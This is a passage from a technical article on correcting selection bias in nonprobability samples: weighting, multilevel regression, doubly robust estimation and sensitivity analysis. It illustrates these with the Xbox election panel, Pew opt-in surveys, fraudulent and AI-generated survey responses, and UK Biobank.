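where $A$ is the dataset and $T_x$ is the known population total of each auxiliary variable. The auxiliary variables can be quantities, such as hours of use, as well as groups. The way the analyst measures the change in the weights determines their form. In a version that Pfeffermann and Sverchkov describe, every weight is proportional to $\exp(x_i^\top \lambda)$, and the analyst chooses the numbers in $\lambda$ to make the totals match. (Machine-learning researchers also call predicted probabilities calibrated when they agree with observed frequencies, which is a different idea.)

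Matching totals of $x$ improves an estimate for $y$ to the extent that $x$ predicts $y$. Suppose that each outcome is a linear prediction plus a remainder, $y_i = x_i^\top \beta + e_i$. The weights reproduce the total of the predictions exactly, so the error in the estimated total of $y$ comes only from the remainders:

$$\sum_{i \in A} w_i y_i - \sum_{i \in U} y_i = \sum_{i \in A} w_i e_i - \sum_{i \in U} e_i.$$

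If $x$ predicts the outcome well, the remainders are small and selection can bias the estimate only slightly. Pfeffermann and Sverchkov therefore say that the method's success depends on auxiliary variables that correlate highly with the outcome. This dependence was also a weakness of Gini and Galvani's sample of Italian districts.

### Estimating the inclusion probabilities

An analyst can also estimate the missing inclusion probabilities and divide by them, as Horvitz and Thompson did with known ones. This takes a second dataset, a probability sample $B$ that records the auxiliary variables but not the outcome. Each person in $B$ has a known weight $d_i$. The analyst chooses a model $\pi(x)$ for the probability of being in dataset $A$, often a logistic regression, and fits it by solving

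$$\sum_{i \in A} x_i = \sum_{i \in B} d_i\, \pi(x_i)\, x_i.$$

The left-hand side counts the people of each kind who are in the dataset, and the right-hand side estimates how many the model predicts. The estimate of the population mean is then

$$\hat{\mu}_{\text{IPW}} = \frac{\sum_{i \in A} y_i / \hat{\pi}(x_i)}{\sum_{i \in A} 1 / \hat{\pi}(x_i)}.$$

Suppose the developer has no record of users' ages, but surveys a random sample of 1,000 users, each with a weight of 1,000, and finds that 300 are over 60. The equation for older people is $500 = 300 \times 1{,}000 \times \pi$, so $\pi$ is 1/600. For younger people it is 1/73.7. The inverses, 600 and 73.7, are the same weights as in post-stratification, so the estimate is again 9.5%. Uncertainty about the age mix raises the standard error from 0.56 to about 0.60 percentage points.

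A simpler approach is to combine the two samples and train a classifier to tell them apart. *Comments on “Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples”*, a published response to Wu, turns the classifier's output into an inclusion probability by multiplying a person's odds of being in $A$ instead of $B$ by their probability of selection into $B$. For older people this is (500/300) × (1/1,000), or 1/600 again.

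Leaving out the last factor causes bias unless everyone had the same chance of entering $B$. Suppose the developer had deliberately drawn 500 older and 500 younger people for $B$ and forgotten to allow for this. The weighted volunteers would match $B$ instead of the population, and the estimated failure rate would be 12.5%.

### Outcome models and multilevel regression

The analyst can instead take the model-based approach. A regression or other prediction method fitted to dataset $A$ gives a predicted outcome $\hat{m}(x)$, and the analyst averages these predictions over the reference sample:

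$$\hat{\mu}_{\text{REG}} = \frac{\sum_{i \in B} d_i\, \hat{m}(x_i)}{\sum_{i \in B} d_i}.$$

This also requires ignorable selection, because the model learns how $x$ relates to $y$ only from people in the dataset. A related method gives each person in the reference sample the outcome of the most similar person in the dataset.

Multilevel regression with post-stratification uses an outcome model to cope with small groups. Pollsters use it to estimate opinion in each American state from a national survey that reached only a handful of people in some of them. For group $j$, with a particular age, region and device, the developer might model the failure rate $\theta_j$ as

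$$\log\frac{\theta_j}{1 - \theta_j} = \beta_0 + a_{\text{age}[j]} + b_{\text{region}[j]} + c_{\text{device}[j]}.$$

The model treats the regional effects as draws from a common normal distribution, whose spread it estimates from the data, and treats the device effects the same way. Estimates for regions with little data therefore move towards the average of all regions. The developer then averages the estimated rates, weighting each by its group's share of the population, $\hat{\mu} = \sum_j N_j \hat{\theta}_j / N$.

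A simplified version shows how strong this pull is. Suppose the model predicts a rate of $\mu_j$ for a group, true group rates typically differ from such predictions by $\tau$, and individual outcomes within the group have variance $\sigma^2$. With $n_j$ people in the group, the estimate is

$$\hat{\theta}_j = \frac{(n_j/\sigma^2)\,\bar{y}_j + (1/\tau^2)\,\mu_j}{n_j/\sigma^2 + 1/\tau^2}.$$

Say the recogniser failed for three of a group's four volunteers, the model predicts 20%, $\tau$ is 5 percentage points and $\sigma^2$ is 0.16. The estimate is 23%, close to the prediction. If it had failed for 300 out of 400, the estimate would be 67%, because 400 volunteers would provide much better evidence that the group is unusual.

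The method can also produce an estimate for a group with no volunteers by extrapolating from similar groups. This works only if the empty group resembles those groups. The method also needs a population count for every combination of the auxiliary variables, whereas raking needs only separate totals for each variable.

### Doubly robust estimation

A doubly robust estimator combines an outcome model with estimated inclusion probabilities. Dai, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks for Doubly Robust Estimation with Nonprobability Survey Samples*, write it as

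$$\hat{\mu}_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{\hat{N}_A} \sum_{i \in A} \frac{y_i - \hat{m}(x_i)}{\hat{\pi}(x_i)} + \frac{1}{\hat{N}_B} \sum_{i \in B} d_i\, \hat{m}(x_i),$$

where $\hat{N}_A$ and $\hat{N}_B$ are the sums of the weights in the two samples. The second term is the average prediction and the first corrects it, as in the estimator that Dagdoug and Haziza describe, but the correction now relies on estimated inclusion probabilities.

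The next table applies this to the volunteers. The recogniser again fails for 20% of the older volunteers and 5% of the younger ones. A wrong outcome model predicts a 5.75% failure rate for everyone, and a wrong set of weights gives everyone the same weight.

| Outcome model | Weights | Average prediction | Correction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rate for each age group | By age | 9.5% | 0 | 9.5% |
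| Separate rate for each age group | Equal | 9.5% | 0 | 9.5% |
| One rate for everyone | By age | 5.75% | +3.75 points | 9.5% |
| One rate for everyone | Equal | 5.75% | 0 | 5.75% |

The estimate is right if either the outcome model or the weights are right. Under ignorable selection, with true values $\pi(x)$ and $m(x)$, the bias is approximately

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i \in U} \left(\frac{\pi(x_i)}{\hat{\pi}(x_i)} - 1\right)\bigl(m(x_i) - \hat{m}(x_i)\bigr).$$

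Each term multiplies an error in the inclusion probability by an error in the prediction, so it vanishes if either error is zero.

This protects against choosing the wrong formula but not against hidden selection. If the recogniser fails for only 12% of the older volunteers and the developer refits the models, the first three rows of the table all become 7.1%. That agreement might wrongly reassure an analyst, because all three estimates rely on the same unrepresentative older volunteers and so have the same error.

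### Machine-learning versions

Recent work replaces the simple regressions in these formulas with methods that detect curves and interactions automatically. The estimates from these methods improve slowly as the sample grows, and their errors can distort a margin of error. The doubly robust estimator reduces this problem because its bias depends on the product of the errors in its two models. If each error shrinks faster than $1/n^{1/4}$ as the sample size $n$ grows, their product shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$, the rate for ordinary sampling error.

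*Debiased machine learning for combining probability and nonprobability survey data* (Seaman, Nyberg and colleagues, 2025) proves that the usual confidence intervals are then valid in large samples if the analyst uses cross-fitting, which means dividing the data into, say, five parts and predicting each part with models trained on the other four. In the paper's simulations, 95% intervals from simple regressions that left out a curve and an interaction contained the true value only 10% of the time in one case. Coverage for the machine-learning versions stayed close to 95% in the same scenarios and never fell below 90%. Without cross-fitting, intervals based on boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, often did worse.

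Dai and colleagues estimate the inclusion probabilities with a neural network. In one of their simulations, both conventional models were wrong, and the conventional doubly robust estimate was about 24% too low, while the estimate with the neural network was within 0.3% of the truth on average. Its outcome model was still wrong because it left out one of the four auxiliary variables, but the network was given all four. The network could not have used that variable if it had been missing from the data.

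*Gradient-Boosted Pseudo-Weighting* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025) estimates the inclusion probabilities with boosted trees, using the settings that make the auxiliary variables in the two samples agree most closely. All three papers assume ignorable selection and positivity, and in Seaman's and Dai's simulations the auxiliary variables fully captured the volunteers' reasons for joining. A more flexible model can estimate the recogniser's failure rate among older volunteers more accurately, but if that rate is 12%, the model's estimate for all users will still be 7.1%.

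Better auxiliary variables can reduce selection bias that a better model cannot. When Seaman and colleagues applied their method to British surveys of sexual behaviour, they could adjust for sexual identity and attitudes as well as age and region.

### How much hidden selection would change the answer

Since the developer cannot test for hidden selection, a sensible next step is to ask how much of it would matter. Let $q$ be the failure rate among volunteers of a given age, and $r$ the chance that someone volunteers if the recogniser fails for them, divided by the chance if it works. Bayes' rule then gives the failure rate among all users of that age:

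$$p = \frac{q}{q + r(1 - q)}.$$

If selection is ignorable, $r$ is 1 and $p$ equals $q$. The table starts from the adjusted estimate of 7.1% and shows what the overall rate would be for smaller values of $r$.

| Chance of volunteering after a failure, relative to after a success | Overall rate if this affects only older users | Overall rate if it affects everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1% | 7.1% |
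| 0.9 | 7.4% | 7.8% |
| 0.8 | 7.9% | 8.7% |
| 0.67 | 8.6% | 10.2% |
| 0.5 | 9.9% | 13.1% |

In the example, the true value is 0.55 for older users and 1 for younger ones, which gives a failure rate of 9.5%. The developer does not know this but can still work out which conclusions are fragile. Suppose the developer wants to advertise a failure rate below 8%. The claim would be false if failures made users of all ages at least 12% less likely to volunteer. A claim that the rate is below 10% would hold until that reduction reached 32%.

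These thresholds ignore sampling error. The confidence interval already reaches 8.0%, so the stronger claim has no room for hidden selection at all.

The developer cannot tell from the dataset whether a 12% effect is realistic, but can compare it roughly with the effects of known characteristics. Younger users were about eight times as likely as older ones to volunteer. Given such a large age effect, the developer would need a good reason to believe that a frustrating experience with the recogniser changes people's willingness to volunteer by less than 12%.

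### Models of nonignorable selection

Some statisticians try to estimate the hidden selection instead of guessing it. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Inference with Nonignorable Non-Probability Survey Samples*, include the outcome in the model for the inclusion probability:

$$P(I = 1 \mid x, y) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(\alpha + x^\top \beta + \gamma y)}.$$

Selection is ignorable if $\gamma$ is zero. The dataset contains no outcomes for people outside it, so estimating $\gamma$ requires further assumptions. These can concern the mathematical form of the models or involve an instrumental variable, which helps predict the outcome but does not directly affect who takes part.

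Microphone quality might serve as an instrumental variable for the recogniser. Return to the 3,000 older volunteers, and suppose that half of the 300,000 older users have poor microphones. The volunteers include 1,425 people with poor microphones, of whom 270 had failures, and 1,575 with good ones, of whom 90 had failures. Let $s$ be the chance of volunteering after a failure and $t$ the chance after a success. If microphone quality affects volunteering only by causing failures, these chances are the same for both kinds of microphone, and the weighted volunteers must add up to 150,000 in each group:

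$$\frac{270}{s} + \frac{1{,}155}{t} = 150{,}000, \qquad \frac{90}{s} + \frac{1{,}485}{t} = 150{,}000.$$

The solution is $s = 0.6\%$ and $t = 1.1\%$, so the 360 failures among the volunteers represent 60,000 failures among older users. The developer recovers the true failure rate of 20% without observing anyone who did not volunteer.

However, the result depends on why people with poor microphones are slightly underrepresented among the volunteers. If they use the service less and are about 10% less likely to volunteer whether or not it fails, the counts would be the same, but the failure rate among older users would be 12.3%. The developer has therefore replaced an untestable assumption about failures with one about microphones, which is an improvement only if the new assumption is easier to defend.

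Simulations by Liu and colleagues show that adjusting under the assumption of ignorable selection can increase or reduce error, depending on how the outcome is related to joining. In one set, people with a positive outcome had about 2.2 times the odds of joining. The raw average was 16% to 17% too high, and the adjusted average was 32% to 38% too high. Two biases had partly cancelled in the raw average, and the adjustment removed only one of them. When people with a positive outcome were instead less likely to join, the same adjustment reduced the error from about 45–51% to about 19–22%.

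Their own estimators had almost no bias in either case but varied a lot. With about 500 people in the dataset and 1,000 in the reference sample, their typical error in the first set of simulations was 29% to 34% of the true value. The raw average had a typical error of only 17%, so making no adjustment was more accurate there than correctly modelling the hidden selection.

Liu and colleagues' analysis of a Spanish survey from January 2021 shows the same trade-off. Among 584 people recruited through online advertising, 44% reported being in a good mood. Adjusting under the assumption of ignorable selection gave about 41%. Using self-rated health as an instrumental variable gave about 31%, with a standard error of 14 percentage points and a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 58%. The estimated $\gamma$ was −0.54 with a standard error of 0.73, which is compatible with ignorable selection. They kept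 the nonignorable model because psychological research suggests that a good mood makes people more willing to take part. But people in a good mood may also be more likely to rate their health highly, and health may affect participation directly.

These models also lose double robustness. Under nonignorable selection, the relationship between $x$ and $y$ in the dataset differs from the one in the population, so the analyst needs the selection model to recover the population relationship. If the selection model is wrong, the outcome predictions will usually be wrong too.

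Pfeffermann and Sverchkov argue that analysts can test such models, contrary to the common view. A population model and a selection model together imply a distribution for the outcomes in the dataset, and an analyst can check whether the observed outcomes fit it. A poor fit means that at least one of the two models is wrong. A good fit is weaker evidence, because every nonignorable model has an ignorable counterpart that fits the same data equally well. Pfeffermann and Sverchkov accept this 2008 result but reply that the ignorable model usually implies a very odd population distribution. Their test is therefore useful to an analyst who has good reason to expect the population to follow a familiar distribution.

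Hidden selection is easier to model when the missing outcomes arrive later. In Israel, buyers and sellers report about 40% of house sales too late for the first monthly estimate of the house price index, and the late sales differ from the prompt ones. Statisticians there used complete data from earlier months to predict the number, characteristics and average price of the late sales. According to Pfeffermann and Sverchkov, this more than halved the size of later revisions to the index.

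## How much bias adjustment has removed

Israel's statisticians could check their correction to the house price index because the late sales reports eventually arrived. Other researchers have tested adjustment similarly, by applying it to a nonprobability sample and comparing the estimate with an election result, a census or a better survey. Adjustment removed nearly all of the error in some of these tests, but in others it removed very little or made the estimate worse.

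### The Xbox election panel

In the 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election, Xbox users could answer a daily poll on how they would vote. *Forecasting elections with non-representative polls* (Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, 2015) analysed 750,148 interviews with 345,858 of these users. Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of the electorate, and people aged 18 to 29 made up 65% and 19% respectively. The raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, but Barack Obama won with 52% of the two-party vote.

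A similar mistake had discredited such polls in 1936. The magazine *Literary Digest* collected more than two million responses by mail, mostly from its own subscribers and from owners of cars and telephones, and predicted an easy win for Alf Landon. Franklin Roosevelt won every state except Maine and Vermont.

Wang and colleagues adjusted the Xbox answers using multilevel regression with post-stratification. Before their first poll, respondents had given their sex, race, age group, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote. The possible combinations of these characteristics form

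$$2 \times 4 \times 4 \times 4 \times 51 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 = 176{,}256$$

groups, or about one for every two respondents, so simple group averages would have been useless. One regression predicted whether a person supported either major candidate, and another predicted whether a major-party supporter favoured Obama. The size of each group came from exit polls of 101,638 voters in 2008, because the usual government survey does not record party. The method therefore needed no information from election day in 2012, although it missed four years of change in the electorate.

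On the day before the election, the adjusted estimate was 0.6 percentage points from the final result. The average error across the states and the District of Columbia was 2.5 points. Women aged 65 and over were rare on the platform, but the estimate of Obama's support among them was 49.5%, against 48.5% in the 2012 exit poll. Estimates for some other groups were further off, and the one for white moderates was 7 points too high. Errors in different groups therefore probably cancelled out to some extent in the national figure.

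The adjustment worked largely because party, ideology and past vote predict a person's next vote so well. Suppose Obama's supporters were 20% less likely to take part than other people in the same group. If 95% of respondents in a group supported Obama, the formula for hidden selection in the previous section gives a true figure of 96%, an error of only one point. If 50% supported him, the true figure would be nearly 56%. Detailed political variables sort people into groups where nearly everyone votes the same way, so hidden selection can cause only small errors.

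Party also mattered for measuring trends. Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) found that little of the apparent movement in the polls reflected changes in opinion. Much of it arose because the relative response rates of Democrats and Republicans changed during the campaign.

The size of the panel also helped, because even at 7% of the sample there were about 24,000 women from whom to estimate women's votes. But the test covers one election, and Wang and colleagues did the analysis after they knew who had won, so it is weaker evidence than a forecast published in advance.

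### Better variables and better algorithms

In a study for Pew Research Center, *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018) separated how much the variables contributed from how much the model did, which the Xbox result does not show. They used three online opt-in samples, each with more than 10,000 American adults, and compared the answers to 24 questions with benchmarks from high-quality government and other surveys.

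Mercer and colleagues adjusted the samples by raking, estimating inclusion probabilities, matching, and combining these methods. In matching, the analyst starts with a set of people who resemble the population, pairs each of them with the most similar survey respondent, and discards the rest of the respondents. They used random forests, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, to judge similarity and estimate the probabilities.

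The researchers ran every method twice. The basic version adjusted for age, sex, education, race and ethnicity, and region. The extended version added party, ideology, voter registration and whether a person was an evangelical Christian. No single survey records all of these for a large sample, so the researchers started with the Census Bureau's American Community Survey and used a model to fill in each person's likely answers to the questions not included in that survey.

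| Adjustment | Average error across 24 questions |
|---|---|
| None | 8.4 points |
| Raking on demographics | 7.7 points |
| Raking on demographics and political variables | 6.3 points |
| Best method on demographics and political variables | 6.0 points |

The political variables reduced the error by 1.4 points, nearly five times the largest gain from replacing raking with a more complex method. The best result removed only about 30% of the original error. With raking on both sets of variables, raising the sample size from 2,000 to 8,000 cut the average margin of error from 1.8 points to 0.5 but left the bias at 6.3 points, another example of Meng's big data paradox.

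*The most important aspect of a statistical analysis* (2018), a blog comment on the study, mostly agrees with it but adds that complex methods can let an analyst adjust for more variables. The multilevel model allowed this adjustment for the Xbox panel, where many of the 176,256 groups must have been empty. Mercer and colleagues did not test multilevel regression because it needs a separate model for each survey question.

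The effect of the political variables depended on the question. For questions about political engagement, such as voting, the average error was 22.3 points before adjustment. Combining all three methods reduced it to 19.4 points with demographics alone and to 10.6 with the political variables added. The share of registered voters in the raw samples was 19 points too high, so correcting it also lowered the share of people who said they had voted. The estimate of 2014 turnout was still 17 points too high, possibly in part because some respondents falsely said they had voted.

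For questions about money, adjustment made the estimates worse. The samples overrepresented people with postgraduate degrees by 6 percentage points and underrepresented people with household incomes of $100,000 or more by 8 points. Weighting by education gave more influence to people with less schooling, who tend to earn less, so it made samples that were already too poor even poorer. Adding voter registration had a similar effect, because registered voters tend to be better off. As in Liu and colleagues' simulations, adjustment removed only one of two offsetting biases. Mercer and colleagues suggested adding a more direct measure of people's economic situation.

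Better weighting variables did not make later opt-in samples as accurate as panels recruited at random. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* reports a 2021 comparison of three opt-in samples with three panels recruited by random sampling of addresses. Pew weighted all six the same way, using variables that included voter registration and volunteering. Across 28 benchmarks, the average error was 5.8 percentage points for the opt-in samples and 2.6 for the random panels. However, the random panels overestimated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, while two of the opt-in samples came within 1 point.

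### False and machine-generated answers

Pew Research Center attributes much of the error in the opt-in samples to "bogus respondents", people who make little effort to answer truthfully. In those samples, 8% of adults answered "yes" to at least 10 of 16 questions, many of which asked about uncommon experiences. The share was 15% among people who said they were under 30 and 19% among those who said they were Hispanic. In the random panels, it was between 1% and 2% for each group.

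Weighting changes how much each answer counts but cannot correct false answers. If 15% of the supposed young adults in a sample answer "yes" to everything, a behaviour with a true rate of 1% will appear to have a rate of about 16%. Many of these respondents probably also lie about their age or ethnicity, so they receive the weight meant for real members of the group. The average error in the opt-in samples was about 11 points for both young and Hispanic adults, compared with 3.6 points in the random panels.

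Such answers may help explain a December 2023 poll in which a large share of young Americans in an opt-in panel seemed to deny the Holocaust. Very few young people did so when Pew surveyed its random panel a few months later, according to the political-science site Good Authority.

Removing false answers is difficult, and it can expose other errors. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) tested three screening methods on 11,114 opt-in respondents surveyed just after the 2024 presidential election, which Donald Trump won by about 2 points. The first method used trap questions, such as whether the person had visited the International Space Station (10% said yes). The second used a commercial service that checked written answers, attentiveness and technical signs of fraud. The third kept only people whose name and address matched a national voter file.

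| Screening | Respondents kept | "Yes" to at least 10 of 15 questions | Estimated result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11,114 | 7% | Tie |
| Trap questions | 9,151 | 1% | Harris ahead by 3 points |
| Commercial service | 5,745 | 2% | Harris ahead by 6 points |
| Match to voter file | 3,977 | 12% | Harris ahead by 7 points |

Trap questions and the commercial service improved the quality of the answers but made the election estimate less accurate. Genuine respondents leaned too far towards Kamala Harris, while bogus ones disproportionately claimed to have voted for Trump. In an earlier survey, respondents who said "yes" to nearly everything had claimed to vote for Joe Biden in 2020, so Mercer suspects that many name the winner. Using the voter file worsened both the quality of the answers and the election estimate. About half of the respondents, most of them genuine, refused to give their name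 and address, while some bogus respondents gave details that matched a real voter.

Estimates of how often AI systems answer surveys are less certain. Mercer classified 1% of the written answers as probably AI-generated, but could detect only those with an obvious AI style. In 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent whose answers passed for human and evaded detection, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. Westwood showed that such fraud was possible but did not measure how common it was.

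A preprint funded by the survey company Prolific tried to measure how many online survey responses come from chatbots, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (April 2026). Prolific's detector flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. In an earlier trial, the detector had correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by chatbots and all 124 completed by people. Westwood objected that Prolific had a financial interest in the result and had not let outside researchers examine the detector. The study also used participants with good records, which may have lowered the rate.

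Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) also argue that Westwood overstates the threat, although one of them works for Prolific and Rothschild, who had worked on the Xbox panel, once advised the company. On this evidence, people who lie for money were a larger problem than chatbots in early 2026. NORC's *Fraudulent respondents and bots in nonprobability surveys* (2026), a literature review, cites estimates that 15% to 30% of market-research responses are fraudulent. Chatbots could quickly become the larger problem, since those in Prolific's study outperformed people on nearly all its measures of answer quality.

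Random recruitment makes large-scale fraud much less profitable. Pew Research Center calculates that someone running five AI accounts on opt-in sites, each completing 200 surveys a day at $1 per survey, could earn $30,000 a month. Nobody can open extra accounts on Pew's own panel, where a member earns about $22 a month at most.

### UK Biobank

UK Biobank's half a million volunteers allow a test of whether weights can correct associations as well as averages. In *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering*, van Alten, Domingue and colleagues (2024) compared these volunteers with 687,491 people in the 2011 census who were of eligible age and lived in the areas the study recruited from. The census had a 95% response rate, so it represents the invited population well.

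The estimate of each volunteer's inclusion probability used ten characteristics, including birth year, education, employment, region, home ownership and self-reported health. Including all pairs of categories gave 4,820 possible predictors. LASSO, a method that drops predictors that contribute little, selected among them.

| | Census | Volunteers | Volunteers after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| In poor health | 9.3% | 4.4% | 8.5% |
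| Home owners | 73.6% | 89.9% | 75.3% |
| Retired | 24.9% | 34.1% | 25.0% |
| With a university degree or equivalent | 27.8% | 33.6% | 29.0% |
| Average age in 2011 | 55.9 | 59.5 | 56.2 |

The weights used all of these characteristics, so the close match for the averages is unsurprising. Associations are a harder test. In the census, people in poor health were about 50 percentage points less likely to have paid work than everyone else, but among the volunteers the gap was 30 points. People born before 1950 were about 5 points more likely than younger people to report poor health in the census, but slightly less likely among the volunteers. This reversal means that poor health was associated with a larger drop in volunteering among older people than among younger ones.

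Weighting removed an average of 87% of the bias in associations between yes-or-no characteristics. When van Alten and colleagues left both characteristics in an association out of the weights, weighting removed about 69%. The lower figure is a better guide to how well the weights would work for characteristics the census does not record, such as smoking. Even that figure may be too high, because the census characteristics are closely related to one another. For example, whether someone is retired is a strong clue to their age, even if age is left out of the weights.

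The correction greatly reduced precision. For associations between characteristics with more than two values, the weighted data were on average about as informative as a representative sample of 157,000 people, or 32% of the number of volunteers. Like the Kish effective sample size, that figure does not account for any remaining bias.

Weighting also changed some medical results. Before weighting, volunteers who did no physical activity had a death rate 1.34 times that of volunteers who did more than 7.5 hours a week. After weighting, the ratio was 2.03, but the census cannot show whether that is closer to the truth. Most of the other associations between habits and mortality changed little.

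*Participation bias in the UK Biobank distorts genetic associations and downstream analyses* (Schoeler, Speed and colleagues, 2023) weighted UK Biobank participants using 14 characteristics from the Health Survey for England. The weights removed an average of 91% of the bias in correlations between those characteristics. The paper then applied the weights to genetic associations for 19 traits. Of 1,690 associations between a genetic variant and a trait, about 25% weakened by at least a fifth, 17% strengthened by at least a fifth, and none changed direction. Correlations between the genetic influences on different traits changed by 0.07 on average and by up to 0.31, though only 5 of the 153 differences were statistically significant.

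One of the genetic results can be checked against a known answer. Genes outside the sex chromosomes should be almost equally common in men and women, so they should not predict a person's sex. Among the volunteers, they appeared to explain 2.1% of the variation in sex, which can happen if genes affect men's and women's willingness to volunteer differently. Weighting reduced the figure to 1.2%, which was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, partly because weighting had also made the estimate less precise. By this measure, the weights removed a little under half of the bias, much less than they removed for the characteristics used to build them.

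The volunteers were not healthier in every respect. *Cancer incidence inconsistency between UK Biobank participants and the population* describes a test in which a prostate-cancer model seemed to underestimate how many cases would occur. A model that is accurate for the population will seem to predict too few cases when researchers test it on volunteers with a higher rate of the disease.

### Carrying experimental results between sites

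Researchers can also use weighting to predict a treatment's effect at a new site. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, tested this on 680 studies at 65 sites, from two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same psychology experiments. For each pair of sites, they predicted the effect at the second site using the full results from the first and only the participants' characteristics from the second, including age, gender, education, income and political ideology. They then compared the prediction with the effect found at the second site.

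The 95% prediction intervals from doubly robust estimation and a form of calibration weighting contained the other site's result too rarely, sometimes less often than intervals that ignored differences between sites. Adjustment did not reliably bring the estimates closer to the target, and the intervals did not account for the remaining uncertainty. Jin and colleagues cite a study by Lu and colleagues of welfare-to-work experiments, in which differences in participants' characteristics explained less than 10% of the differences between sites.

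Write $m_P(X)$ for the average effect at site $P$ among people with characteristics $X$, and $m_Q(X)$ for the same average at site $Q$. The difference between the sites' overall effects is

$$\theta_Q - \theta_P = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[m_P(X)] - \mathbb{E}_P[m_P(X)]}_{\text{covariate shift}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[m_Q(X) - m_P(X)]}_{\text{conditional shift}}.$$

Weighting can correct covariate shift, the part of a difference in results that comes from a different mix of people. It leaves conditional shift, which arises because the effect differs even among people with the same recorded characteristics.

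In the earlier example of the speech recogniser's noise filter, the average effect at site $P$ is 4.5 points if half of the people there are over 60. At site $Q$ only 30% are over 60, so adjusting for age predicts an effect of 3.1 points. If the filter lowers failures among older people by 6 points at $Q$ instead of the 8 at $P$, the true average effect at $Q$ is 2.5 points. Covariate shift then accounts for 1.4 points of the 2-point difference between the sites, and conditional shift for the other 0.6.

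Jin and colleagues propose using the visible differences between sites to estimate how large the invisible ones might be. They measure how far apart the sites are on each recorded characteristic, in standard deviations, and combine these distances into one number:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{\left(\mathbb{E}_Q[X_\ell] - \mathbb{E}_P[X_\ell]\right)^2}{\mathrm{Var}_P(X_\ell)}},$$

where $L$ is the number of characteristics. They also divide the conditional shift by the standard deviation of the individual variation that the characteristics do not predict. In most comparisons, the conditional shift measured in this way was smaller than the distance between the sites' characteristics.

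Although the characteristics explain little and are of little use for correcting the estimate, they can indicate how much wider the interval should be. Suppose the sites' characteristics differ by 0.2 standard deviations. If the part of the outcome that the characteristics predict has a standard deviation of 0.1, weighting will change the estimate by only about 0.02. If the unpredicted part has a standard deviation of 1, the bound still allows a conditional shift of up to 0.2. Intervals that used this bound contained the target result about as often as they should and were much shorter than intervals based on the worst possible shift.

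A model of random differences between sites offers an explanation. It divides the population into many small groups and makes each a little more or less common at the new site, by chance. These changes affect recorded and unrecorded characteristics alike. For any recorded characteristic, the squared difference between the two samples, in standard-deviation units, then averages about

$$\frac{1}{n_P} + \frac{1}{n_Q} + \delta^2,$$

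where $n_P$ and $n_Q$ are the sample sizes and $\delta^2$ is the strength of the random changes. A researcher can estimate $\delta^2$ from the recorded characteristics and use it to limit the likely size of the conditional shift.

The bound can fail when selection is systematic. Jin and colleagues limit their claim to settings like these replication projects, where laboratories tried to follow the same procedure and departed from it only in small, unplanned ways. As a counterexample, they give a study of university students followed by one that recruits only middle-aged people.

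The bound can fail badly, as it does for the volunteers who matched the recogniser's users by age. The two groups do not differ in age, so the method would suggest little or no conditional shift, yet the recogniser fails for 12% of the older volunteers and 20% of older users. Many opt-in panels also use quotas to match the population on age, sex and education. These quotas make the observed differences small but do not necessarily reduce the unobserved ones.

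Jin and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting*, allow for systematic and random differences together. A hospital may specialise in older patients, which is systematic, while referral patterns also vary by chance. They reweight the data to correct the systematic difference and treat the rest as noise. If all the differences are random, their estimate of the average outcome at site $Q$ is

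$$\hat{\theta}_Q = \frac{1}{n_P}\sum_{i \in P}\left(y_i - \hat{m}(x_i)\right) + \alpha\,\bar{m}_P + (1-\alpha)\,\bar{m}_Q.$$

Here $\hat{m}$ is a model that predicts the outcome from $x$, and $\bar{m}_P$ and $\bar{m}_Q$ are its average predictions for the people at each site. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, determines how much the estimate relies on site $P$. If the average predictions are 10% at $P$ and 8% at $Q$, and the model's errors at $P$ average zero, setting $\alpha$ to 0.5 gives 9%. A larger $\alpha$ makes sense when the sample from $Q$ is small, which makes its average noisy. Ordinary weighting would instead adjust for every difference in characteristics between the two samples, including those due to chance.

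On three real multi-site datasets, the new methods had lower mean squared error than the usual weighting methods. Their intervals also contained the target result more often where ordinary adjustment had produced intervals that were too narrow. However, the estimator is unbiased only on average over many possible target sites, so it can be biased for the single deployment population a developer usually has.

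### Conditions for successful adjustment

Adjustment worked much better on the Xbox panel, which was 93% male, than on Pew's opt-in samples, whose demographics vendors had already balanced with quotas. The size of the original imbalance is therefore a poor guide to how much bias will remain. It matters more whether selection is ignorable given the variables used for adjustment. Selection into the Xbox panel was nearly ignorable for votes once Wang and colleagues had adjusted for party and past vote, but selection into the Pew samples was not ignorable for financial questions, because respondents were poorer than other people with the same education.

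The analyst also needs reliable population figures for the variables that matter. These came from the 2008 exit polls for the Xbox panel and from the census for UK Biobank. The two large vaccination surveys remained biased despite weighting, and neither weighted by party. Party figures become outdated, and Mercer and colleagues warn that weighting to old ones could hide real changes in public opinion.

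These conditions are easier to meet for elections than for most machine-learning data, because pollsters know from past elections which characteristics predict a vote. The developer of the speech recogniser has no past count of failures to learn from. The closest equivalent might be the service's log of how often each user immediately repeats a request, since people often do this after a failure. The log covers all million users, so the developer could weight the volunteers to match it. If people who often repeat requests are also less likely to volunteer, this weighting should remove bias that weighting by age would miss. It would not help with users who give up after a single failure, because they leave no repeated requests in the log.

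## Training a model on data that do not match its users

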